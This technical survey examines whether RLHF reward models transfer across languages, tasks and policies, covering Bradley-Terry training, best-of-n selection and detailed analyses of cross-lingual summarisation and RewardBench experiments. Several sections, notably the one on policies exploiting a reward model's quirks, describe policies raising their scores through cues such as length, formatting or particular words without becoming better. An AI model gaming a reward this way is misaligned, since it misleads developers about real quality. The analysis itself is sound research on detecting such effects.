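# Transfer of learned reward models across languages, tasks and policies

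## What a reward model learns, and two explanations of why it might transfer

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response from a language model, the kind of program that generates text in ChatGPT and similar systems. Developers train the reward model on human or machine judgements of quality, so that responses people prefer tend to get higher scores. They then use the scores to choose between responses or to train the language model further. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two they prefer.

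Such judgements are expensive, and most of the public ones concern English text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose datasets of judgements, including its own, and found that only two covered more than one language. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions helped make its dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Developers therefore have good reason to reuse an existing reward model on responses unlike those in its training data. The reward model transfers if its scores remain useful on those responses.

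### From preference pairs to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. The network is usually a modified language model. An ordinary language model's final layer gives a probability to every possible next word. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually append a linear layer, or replace the final layers with one, so that the network instead outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

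To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. For responses A and B to the same prompt it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's score is higher by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the chance is about 67%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

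Training then adjusts the network to make the marked preferences as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the network orders it correctly with a gap of 2, and 2.13 if it orders it incorrectly with the same gap. Adding a constant to the scores of every response to a prompt does not change the loss, so preference data leave that constant undetermined, along with several other things about the reward. More important here, the loss contains no term for quality. If the longer response wins most comparisons, a network that measures length will lower the loss, and length is much easier to detect than a false claim.

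### Choosing and training with the scores

The language model whose responses the reward model scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method: the developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Its effect is moderate because it can only pick from what the policy already writes. Researchers measure the effect by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples.

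Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to the scores alone, the policy might drift into text that no longer resembles its earlier output, and developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β (log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y|x) the probability it gave at the start, and β a number that sets the price of moving. The average of the bracketed term is the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that maximises the whole expression gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the score therefore enter exponentially. With β at 0.1, half a point that a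 response does not deserve raises its odds about 148-fold against an otherwise equal rival. When such training goes on after true quality has begun to fall, researchers speak of overoptimisation.

### Changes of language, task and policy

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described a reward model that learns what to achieve and a policy that learns how to achieve it. They listed as one advantage that developers could plug a more capable agent into the same set-up, which assumes a good deal of transfer. They therefore wanted the reward model to be accurate in situations the agent had never visited, so that it could draw the agent towards untried good behaviour and away from untried bad behaviour. They also conceded that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data, and that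 no principled solution was in sight.

With language models, the reward model's inputs can change in language, as when a network that learned from English summaries scores Turkish ones, or in task, from summarising to solving equations. The policy can also change, when a different language model writes the responses or the same one does after further training. A change of policy is the easiest to overlook because the prompts and the language may stay the same. Researchers at Anthropic described a similar change in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward model, trained only on text written by language models, badly misjudged some poor answers that the researchers had written by hand, and they suggested the unfamiliar authorship as a possible reason.

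Experiments rarely isolate one change completely. For example, when researchers use an English reward model to train a policy that writes Spanish, the language differs from the start and the policy also changes with each training step.

### Accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy

Researchers test transfer in two ways. One is to measure accuracy by giving the reward model labelled pairs of responses from the new language, task or policy and counting how often it scores the better response higher. Guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes most of its test harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%.

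The other way is to use the scores, through best-of-n or training, and judge the resulting responses. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers these responses to those of a comparison model, such as the original policy. This is closer to what developers care about, but it requires more resources, and a bad result may be due to the training procedure rather than the reward model.

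In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising a policy against it. They built ten reward models from the same base by reversing different proportions of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the gold reward, the standard of true quality, and the other nine as proxies for it. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimising against the gold reward directly. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the reward models perfectly. Proxies of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

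The link between accuracy and best-of-n results weakened further when the task changed. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. The errors in this experiment came from randomly reversed labels, and a reward model that had learned a systematic error might behave worse than its accuracy suggests.

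Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results. The scores were useful but not sufficient for predicting reinforcement learning results, which also depended on whether the reward model and policy came from the same model family. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a policy is likely to produce, and a policy learns little from scores that hardly differ.

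### Quality or cue

A reward model that passes one of these tests after a change may have learned abstract quality, the property that raters were judging, which is the same in German as in English and in a strong model's answer as in a weak one's. Wu and colleagues reasoned this way when they proposed reusing reward models across languages. A good English response is generally still good after translation into Spanish, so a model that understands both languages and can judge the English response should be able to judge the Spanish one. They called the premise a weak assumption, meaning one that is easily met, except for tasks where culture matters more.

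The alternative is that the reward model has learned a cue, a feature that accompanies the judgement in the training data but isn't what the raters judged, and that the cue happens to carry over. Length is a commonly suspected cue. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the length of outputs and their rewards. A cue can also be a quirk of formatting. Wang and colleagues note that in the mathematics portion of RewardBench, the correct solutions put the final answer in a typeset box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading with the word "Answer". A network could do well there by detecting the box, without doing any arithmetic.

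Whether a cue carries over depends on the cue and on whether the language, the task or the policy changes. A long summary is normally still long when translated into Vietnamese, and a boxed answer is still boxed. A preference for particular English words does not carry over, and Wu and colleagues suggest that reward models do pick up such language-specific artefacts. A preference for length that works for chat may be useless or harmful when the task is to give a short exact answer. Training a policy against the scores will tend to produce more of the cue, whether or not quality also improves.

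Most reward models may well contain some of both. A network with billions of parameters can learn a rough measure of correctness and a precise measure of length, and the training loss doesn't rule this out. It is then useful to ask how much of the score depends on each, and whether a given experiment can separate their effects.

### The correlated cue in numbers

Suppose every response has a quality q and a cue c, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is p. If a reward model scores responses only on c, how often will it rank two random responses correctly by quality?

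The difference in quality between the two responses and the difference in cue are again normal, with the same correlation p, and the order is right whenever the two differences have the same sign. Statisticians call the probability that the signs match, minus the probability that they do not, Kendall's tau. For this distribution it equals (2/π) arcsin(p), a formula that appears in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). Since the two probabilities sum to one,

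accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(p)/π

The table applies the formula to three values of p and includes, for comparison, a reward model that scores the equally weighted sum q + c. It also shows the average quality of the response that the cue-only model picks out of 16, in standard deviations above or below the policy's average. A perfect judge of quality would average 1.77 above.

| Correlation p | Accuracy, cue only | Accuracy, equal mixture | Quality gained by best-of-16, cue only |
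|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 89.8% | +1.41 |
| 0.2 | 56.4% | 78.2% | +0.35 |
| −0.3 | 40.3% | 70.2% | −0.53 |

Suppose p is 0.8 in the English training data. If it is still 0.8 after translation into Spanish, the reward model transfers perfectly on both tests. Its accuracy does not drop, and best-of-16 improves the Spanish responses as much as the English ones, even though the reward model does not measure quality. But if a different policy writes the responses and produces the cue freely in good and bad answers alike, so that p falls to 0.2, the reward model is barely better than chance. If p falls to −0.3, the reward model picks worse responses than random selection would.

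The reward model did not change between the rows. Wen and colleagues analysed a related case in which the score equals quality plus independent random noise. The same accuracy formula holds, with p as the correlation between score and quality. Their noise is a fixed defect of the reward model, whereas p in the cue example is a property of the collection of responses, so a researcher can learn its value for a new collection only by measuring it there.

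So successful transfer under one change is weak evidence that a reward model has learned quality, unless the change breaks the cue, because both explanations predict success when the cue survives. Experiments are informative when they hold quality fixed and remove or reverse the cue, for instance by putting correct and incorrect solutions into the same format. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a reward model that does badly in Turkish may have relied on an English cue or may just read Turkish poorly. In the second case, the failure is little evidence about what the model learned from the English data.

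The equal mixture shows how gradually a real reward model could lose accuracy. Its accuracy falls by almost 20 points from the top row to the bottom row but stays well above chance. Someone who tested only the bottom row could correctly report that the reward model transfers, but would miss the drop.

### Rater agreement as a ceiling

If labels were perfect, accuracy alone would show whether a model relied on the cue, because a model that judged only quality would score 100% and the cue-only model would score 79.5%. Actual labels come from people, who often agree with one another only about two times in three, while two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Wu and colleagues quote agreement of 63% for English summaries and 67% for Spanish ones in the dataset they used. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a further human rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. *DMoERM*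 (2024) gives a range of 60 to 75% from earlier studies. Agreement was higher among the labellers OpenAI hired for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Those who supplied the training data, whom OpenAI had chosen by a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Assume that each pair has a true order and that every rater independently reports it with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree two thirds of the time, a is about 0.79, and a flawless reward model will match a single rater's label only 79% of the time. The cue-only model, which doesn't measure quality but has a true accuracy of 79.5%, will appear to score 67%. The gap between the two models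 therefore shrinks from more than 20 points to 12.

The limit also depends on how often raters agree. Under the same assumptions, it is about 75% when they agree 63% of the time and about 79% when they agree 67% of the time. A reward model could therefore score about four points higher on Spanish summaries than on English ones only because the Spanish raters were more consistent.

The assumptions idealize how people label responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance of a correct label as depending on the rater's ability and the distance between the two responses, so most mistakes occur on near-ties. Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken, because people want different things from an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward model scores was about as large on pairs that split raters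 as on pairs with high agreement. A large score gap is therefore poor evidence that people would agree on which response is better.

Dataset builders can raise the ceiling by making the judgements more consistent. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. Agreement in the resulting data is high, at 0.89 on a statistic that has a maximum of 1 and penalises large disagreements most. They credit the filtering as well as stricter recruitment and quality control. Because of the filtering, the figure describes agreement on the remaining pairs, not how often people agree in general.

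Another remedy is to use pairs in which one response is demonstrably worse, such as a program with a bug. Lambert and colleagues built much of RewardBench from such pairs, after observing that disagreement between raters limited accuracy on older test sets to about 60 to 70%. The five leading reward models scored between 96.9% and 99.4% on the ordinary chat section, but none of the top twenty exceeded 75.3% on the average of the older sets. That is slightly above the quoted limit, which would be expected if a reward model can predict the common view better than one rater predicts another. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students each labelled the same 50 RewardBench items, drawn from those that the ten best models most often got wrong. Their majority verdict matched the official label 98% of the time, so nearly all the errors on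 those items were the models' mistakes rather than faulty labels.

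## Summaries in six languages: aligning a model with another language's reward model

A researcher can test transfer between languages directly by training a reward model on judgements in one language, using it to improve a policy that writes in another, and asking readers of the second language whether the responses got better. Wu and colleagues did this in 2024 and presented the approach as new. Most of their ratings came from an earlier project, *SEAHORSE* (2023), which found that a scoring model trained on six languages could predict human ratings of summaries in many others. *SEAHORSE* tested only prediction, while Wu and colleagues used the scores to change what a policy wrote.

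### One question asked in six languages

The Seahorse dataset contains 96,645 summaries of news articles and how-to guides in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Raters answered up to six yes-or-no questions about each summary. Wu and colleagues used only the last, which asks whether the summary concisely represents the information in the article. The answer comes close to an overall verdict, because raters who found that a summary contained unsupported information or missed the main ideas also called it not concise more than 99% of the time.

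The raters judged single summaries instead of pairs, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply. Instead, the formula 1/(1 + exp(−r)) converts the network's score r into the probability that a rater would answer yes, and training makes the raters' answers as probable as possible. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per language, using 14,031 ratings for English and between 7,679 and 8,741 for each of the others.

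The policies were versions of mT5-XL, a multilingual language model with 3.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each target language, the researchers first trained the model on example summaries in that language. They then improved this starting policy with each of the six reward models, using both best-of-64 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The six reward models and six target languages make 36 pairs, and in 30 of them the reward model's language differs from the target language.

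A second experiment used OpenAssistant, a collection of chat transcripts with preference pairs, and a small Google model called PaLM-2-XXS. There were 22,076 training pairs in English, 13,714 in Spanish and 2,627 in Russian. Reinforcement learning brought little improvement even when the reward model's language matched the target language, a difficulty OpenAssistant's creators had also reported, so the dialogue results come from best-of-64.

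Wu and colleagues scored the responses with the target language's own reward model. They also used two much larger language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, to choose between each new response and one from the starting policy. Native or advanced speakers compared English and Spanish responses in the same way. The 100 human comparisons for each best-of-64 combination give a 95% margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points, and the 250 for each reinforcement learning combination give one of about six.

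The six sets of ratings have much in common besides language. All raters followed the same English instructions, and those working in other languages were bilingual in English. The systems that wrote the summaries were mostly the same across languages and varied widely in quality. One was a small mT5 model whose training had stopped after 250 steps. Only 10% of its summaries passed the conciseness question, compared with 56% for a fine-tuned version of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. Raters also found only 43% of the mT5 model's summaries free of needless repetition. A reward model could therefore predict many ratings correctly in all six languages by detecting repeated phrases, with little understanding of the languages themselves.

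### Foreign reward models did as well on average

The table gives the percentage win rates for best-of-64 summaries, as judged by PaLM-2-L. Each row is a reward model and each column is the language of the summaries.

| Reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
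| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

The win rate is above 50% in 26 of the 30 combinations with different languages. It averages 58.8% over those 30 and 58.7% over the six combinations with matching languages. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averages are 58.4% and 58.6%, respectively. So on average it made almost no difference whether the reward model came from the target language.

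Results vary more between individual combinations. The foreign reward model beats the native one in 17 of the 30 cases. The English reward model is the best choice for every target language, and outside English it beats the native one by four to seven points. The order changes under reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model, one of the weakest in the table, produces better policies than the native reward model in all five other languages.

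Human judges mostly agreed that the summaries had improved. They preferred the best-of-64 summaries in 52 to 69% of comparisons, depending on the combination, and those from reinforcement learning in 59 to 66%. The often-quoted figure of over 70% comes from dialogue, where English responses selected by the Spanish reward model won 71.4% of comparisons. Those selected by the English reward model won 67.6%, but with 100 comparisons each, the difference could easily be chance. Results were much weaker for Spanish responses, which won 52.0% of the time when selected by the English reward model and 56.4% when selected by the Spanish one. Neither is clearly better than the starting policy.

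The two language-model judges agreed with people on 62 to 69% of the summary comparisons, about as often as people agree with one another, and with each other on 71 to 72%. Wu and colleagues took this as confirmation that the judges are reliable, but also as a sign that they have similar preferences. If both judges favour a cue that the reward models also learned, their agreement is not independent evidence of quality.

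### Translating the training data instead

An alternative is to translate the ratings data. A developer who has English ratings and wants to improve Turkish summaries can machine-translate the English examples and train a Turkish reward model on the result. Wu and colleagues tried this with Google Translate for all 30 language pairs and got an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for using the foreign reward model directly. Direct use also requires training fewer reward models, since one serves every target language.

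About three quarters of direct use's 1.3-point advantage over translation comes from English as the source language. With English, direct use averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%. Across the other five source languages, the two methods differ by less than half a point. For Russian ratings, translation was better by about two points. The comparison therefore supports using an English reward model directly, but it provides little evidence that direct use is better in general.

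A later experiment in mathematics found a similar tie. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that score each step of a solution. One was trained only on English solutions, and others were each trained on machine translations into a single test language. For each of 500 competition problems, each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions. Across seven languages, the English reward model's choices were correct 43.1, 43.6 and 54.9% of the time, depending on which of three models wrote the solutions. The single-language reward models' choices were correct 42.5, 43.3 and 55.1% of the time. A reward model trained on all seven languages equalled or slightly exceeded the better result each time.

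This is useful corroboration because a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of the judge's preferences. Transfer is also easier in mathematics, since equations look much the same in German and Chinese.

### Can a policy exploit a foreign reward model's quirks?

It is surprising that a foreign reward model can beat a native one, which was trained on ratings in the language it scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch prevents the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. For example, the Spanish summaries with good ratings might happen to contain the word *según* ("according to") more often than the bad ones. The Spanish reward model would then learn to score a summary slightly higher whenever the word appears. A policy that writes Spanish could use the word to raise its score without writing better summaries, and best-of-64 would favour the samples that contain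 it. A policy that writes Turkish would almost never produce the word, so the error would have almost no effect. Wu and colleagues compare this to regularisation, techniques that stop a model from fitting accidental features of its data.

One of their three pieces of evidence is that foreign reward models beat native ones much less often when the target language's reward model was the judge than when PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 was. We would expect this if the native reward model rewards its own quirks. But we would also expect it if the model's errors had nothing to do with particular words, because responses selected for a high score on a reward model tend to get a high score from that model, or from one trained on the same ratings. The result shows that a native reward model is a biased judge of its own selections, but it doesn't identify the source of the bias.

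A reward model trained on translated ratings learns from the same judgements as the original, but its word-level quirks are in the target language, where the policy can exploit them. If the hypothesis is right, it should do worse than the original, and on average it did. Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence because translation errors would have the same effect. The gap was also concentrated in English, which weakens the evidence further because the hypothesis doesn't explain why translation should harm English ratings most.

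The most direct evidence comes from a test of how far the scores depend on individual words. Wu and colleagues applied each reward model to summaries in each language and fitted a bag-of-words regression to the scores. This kind of regression gives each word a weight and predicts a summary's score by adding the weights of its words, ignoring their order. The R-squared, which is the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for, was 0.65 when a reward model scored its own language and 0.63 when it scored another.

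The difference has the predicted sign, but it amounts to two hundredths of the variation, and Wu and colleagues report no test of whether it exceeds chance. The size of both numbers is more striking. A reward model trained on Turkish ratings was trained on no ratings of German text, yet counts of German words predict such a model's scores for German summaries almost as well as they predict the German reward model's scores. Most of what the regression detects is therefore not specific to the German reward model. It could be length or repetition, which both affect word counts, or the topic of the article. It could also be a quirk that survives translation, because multilingual networks often represent a word and its translation similarly. Part of the fit may also be an artefact, because the smallest set had only 194 summaries, far fewer than the number of different words a regression could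 use.

If a mismatch protects against exploitation, foreign reward models should have an advantage even when they are not English. With English excluded as both source and target, the foreign reward models in the table have an average win rate of 59.6% and the native ones 59.3%, which is practically a tie. The hypothesis could still be right if reward models also score unfamiliar languages less accurately and this cancels the protection, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Someone could do so by finding the words that each reward model overrates, removing them from the candidate responses and checking whether the native reward model catches up. Even if the explanation is correct, it covers only word-level cues, not a preference for length or a dislike of repeated phrases.

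### Accuracy and the length rule

Wu and colleagues also measured how accurately each reward model predicted the human judgements. For summaries, accuracy is the share of yes-or-no ratings the model got right. Always giving the more common answer scores 59.1% on average over the six languages. Native reward models average 70.2% and foreign ones 66.7%, so a foreign reward model keeps about two thirds of the native one's lead over this baseline.

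These leads are modest, and some almost disappear. On Vietnamese summaries, the rule already scores 67.9% and the native reward model 71.3%, while the Spanish and Russian reward models score below the rule. Disagreement among raters accounts for part of this. In the Seahorse data, two raters gave the same answer to the conciseness question only 72% of the time. Accuracy still clearly dropped from native to foreign reward models, by three and a half points, but the average win rate did not.

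A second comparison tested whether the reward models were only measuring length. For summaries, it used a rule that answered yes to everything on one side of a length threshold, with the side and the threshold chosen on the training data. In five of the six languages, this rule was no better than always giving the more common answer, and in German it was less than four points better. The summary reward models had therefore learned something other than a simple length threshold.

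In dialogue, the rule always chose the longer response or always chose the shorter one, depending on which had worked better on the training data. It scored 66.1% on English pairs, 68.1% on Spanish and 71.1% on Russian, and it beat the reward model in five of the nine combinations. The Russian reward model, which had the least training data, scored lower than the rule in all three languages, including Russian.

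The reward models chose the same response as the length rule in 72.6% of pairs. Two methods that are each right about two thirds of the time will often both be right, and Wu and colleagues calculated that these two would agree 56.6% of the time if their errors were unrelated. They rightly point out that the reward models do not rely on length alone, since 72.6% is far from complete agreement.

The excess is still large. Combined with the average accuracies, it implies that the reward models were right in nearly 80% of the pairs where the length rule was right, but only in about 40% of the pairs where it was wrong, so when the rule chose the worse response, they usually did too. The figures do not prove that the network measures length itself, since people may like content that tends to make answers longer, such as thorough explanations. But the dialogue results are poor evidence that it measures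 abstract quality, because differences in length remain after translation and a judge who also favours length would record a high win rate.

### What failed to predict the best source language

A reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted the win rate of the policies it produced. If the reward models transferred because they recognised good summaries, the more accurate ones should have produced better policies. Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages for each target by accuracy and by win rate, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. The average was 0.1 for both best-of-64 and reinforcement learning, which means that the two rankings put a pair of source languages in the same order only about 55% of the time.

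Noise may be part of the reason. Many of the reward models differ in accuracy by only one or two points, which is within the sampling error for validation sets of one or two thousand ratings. The two measurements also use different summaries. Accuracy is measured on summaries from up to nine systems, ranging from very bad to good, while best-of-64 requires choosing between samples from one policy, which are presumably more alike. A reward model could be good at recognising an undertrained system but mediocre at choosing between similar summaries.

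Similarities between the languages did not predict win rates either. Wu and colleagues tested whether win rates were higher when two languages shared a feature, using 123 features from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammar and sound systems. No feature was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. Russian, the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin script, was a poor source, but one language is too few to show that the script was the reason.

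They also report that the ranking of source languages did not match the amount of data, either in mT5's original training or in the ratings. This is less clear for the ratings. Averaging each row of the table above ranks the languages English, German, Turkish, Spanish, Vietnamese, Russian. Ranking them by number of ratings gives the same order, except that Spanish moves up to second. More ratings may well have made a better reward model for best-of-64, and English had over 60% more than any other language. But the number of ratings does not explain the reinforcement learning results, where Vietnamese did best with the second-smallest set.

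The last candidate, KL divergence from the starting policy, ranged from 0.01 to 4.37 across the reinforcement learning runs and had no clear relation to the win rate. Wu and colleagues saw no sign of overoptimisation. The Russian policies stayed close to their starting point, with a KL divergence of at most 0.15, and GPT-4 gave them win rates between 50.0 and 52.5%. Even the Russian reward model had almost no effect on them, so those six runs provide very little evidence about transfer.

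### Missing examples, rarer languages and local knowledge

A reward model from another language removes the need for ratings in the target language, but the starting policy still needs example summaries. Wu and colleagues translated English examples into the other five languages and then applied best-of-64 with the English reward model. The results were worse than the ordinary starting policy in all five languages, with a win rate of only 14.4% in German. Much of the loss came from style, since the English examples came from different publications, and some came from translation errors. Reinforcement learning made up for the loss in every language except German.

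Wu and colleagues acknowledge that all their languages have relatively plentiful text, and that rarer ones might behave differently. Later work gives reason to expect this. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on translated preference pairs in 23 languages and found that they did better in languages with more resources. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages were often unreliable on Indian languages with little data. Neither result contradicts the summary experiment, because mT5 was trained on a good deal of text in all six languages.

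Best-of-64 also compares only responses to the same prompt in the same language, so it cannot show whether a reward model uses the same scale in every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested this on English prompts and responses and their translations in *M-RewardBench*. The four reward models they examined often ordered more than 90% of pairs correctly, but gave identical content higher scores in Hindi, Arabic or Hebrew than in English or Italian. On a set of safety questions, applying the same cut-off to one model's scores in both languages accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian versions. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher in languages with less available text, and that the models' uncertainty explained only part of the effect.

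A shift that applies equally to all responses in a language does not change their order, so it would not have changed the win rates in the summary experiment. Those win rates therefore cannot show whether scores are comparable across languages. A reward model may rank two Ukrainian summaries correctly yet score them differently from their English translations. This would matter if a policy could choose its language, because training might then reward it for switching.

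Wu and colleagues also expected less transfer where quality depends on culture. Summaries of news articles avoid most of this problem because the article determines what is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, studied questions that do depend on culture, such as those about local customs and idioms. They took 300 responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and altered either the cultural fact or something superficial, such as the wording or the language. Of the five reward models with a numerical output, all but the best one changed their scores more for the superficial changes than for the factual ones.

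## English reward models against models trained in the target language

In the summary experiment, each language had its own summaries, raters and number of ratings, and any of these could explain why the English reward model did best. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed these differences in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* by using the same preference judgements for every language. They collected about 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. In all four other languages, the English reward models were more accurate than the models trained in that language. Hong and colleagues concluded that English is a *lingua franca* for reward modelling. Their main results support this, but the results in their appendix make it doubtful.

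### One set of judgements in five languages

The pairs came from five English datasets, mostly about helpfulness and safety. For more than half of the pairs, language models had written both responses and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, had ranked them. Hong and colleagues started from two multilingual language models with three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They tested the reward models on their own translations of RewardBench, which has sections for easy chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code.

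The table gives the accuracy of the target-language and English reward models, averaged over the four sections. The last four columns give the English model's lead in each section, in percentage points.

| Test language, base model | Target-language model | English model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama | 75.0 | 79.3 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 |
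| Spanish, Qwen | 75.5 | 78.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| Italian, Llama | 73.0 | 79.0 | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 |
| Italian, Qwen | 75.8 | 79.0 | +6.1 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Korean, Llama | 67.3 | 71.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 |
| Korean, Qwen | 68.5 | 72.8 | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 |
| Chinese, Llama | 65.6 | 70.2 | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 |
| Chinese, Qwen | 69.4 | 72.2 | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 |

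The English models outscore the target-language models by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average, and much of this lead comes from the reasoning section. Without that section, the mean lead across the four languages falls from 4.8 to 1.7 points with Llama and from 3.2 to 1.2 points with Qwen. In Chinese, the English models then fall behind because they do so badly on easy chat.

Hong and colleagues describe the transfer as strong, which is a fair description when the comparison is with a model trained in the target language. The transfer looks weaker when the comparison is with the English Llama model's own score on the original English test. That score is 90.0%, 40 points above guessing. The model's margin over guessing is nearly three quarters as large in Spanish and Italian, and only about half as large in Korean and Chinese.

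### Original and translated training data

An important confound in the comparison is that the English reward models were trained on original text and the others on machine translations. A translation can obscure the flaw that made one response worse or add an error to the better one, while the preference label stays the same. The English models may therefore have performed better because their data were cleaner.

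The appendix makes a partial test possible because it reports every training language on every test language. These are the average accuracies of the Llama models:

| Trained on | English test | Spanish test | Italian test | Korean test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 71.6 | 70.2 |
| Spanish | 80.9 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Italian | 79.0 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
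| Korean | 79.6 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | 81.0 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

The Chinese reward model is the worst of the five at judging Chinese. Leaving out the English models and the English test makes the comparison fairer, because every remaining model learned from translations. This leaves 24 cases, across both base models, in which a reward model scores a language other than its own. It beats the native reward model in 14 of them, with an average lead of 0.2 points for Llama and about half a point for Qwen. This is practically a tie, as in the summary experiment with English excluded, so a mismatch of languages is not an advantage in itself. The English models have some further advantage, but we can't tell from these data whether it comes from the language or from training on original rather than translated text.

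To separate the two explanations, someone could translate the English pairs into Korean and back, then train an English reward model on the result. If this model lost the four-point lead, translation damage would be the likely cause.

Model size also matters. Hong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on each version of the data. The English model trailed the target-language model by 0.9 points in Spanish, but led by 0.9 in Italian, 0.6 in Korean and 1.1 in Chinese. The Spanish model beat the English one in Spanish, Italian and Chinese, although it was trained only on translations. Perhaps a larger network is less affected by flawed training text. These results give developers little reason to prefer English data for a model of this size, except that English data are easier to get.

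Translation may have affected the test as well. Every model in the table does best on the English test, including those trained in other languages. The Chinese Llama model orders 86.6% of the reasoning pairs correctly in English but only 52.6% in Chinese. It clearly learned some feature that separates good solutions from bad ones, and either the Chinese test obscured that feature or the model could not use it in Chinese. It is hard to tell whether the feature was correctness, because the good and bad solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs also differ in formatting.

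Some outside evidence suggests that the Chinese test was at fault. *M-RewardBench* also translates RewardBench, using Google Translate and leaving out items that translate badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.8% on that Chinese version and 72.1% on the one by Hong and colleagues. In Spanish the gap was only 1.5 points. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or versions of GPT-4o, but that would not obviously lower the Chinese score more than the Spanish one. The gain of 26.7 points in Chinese reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how much English training helps in general.

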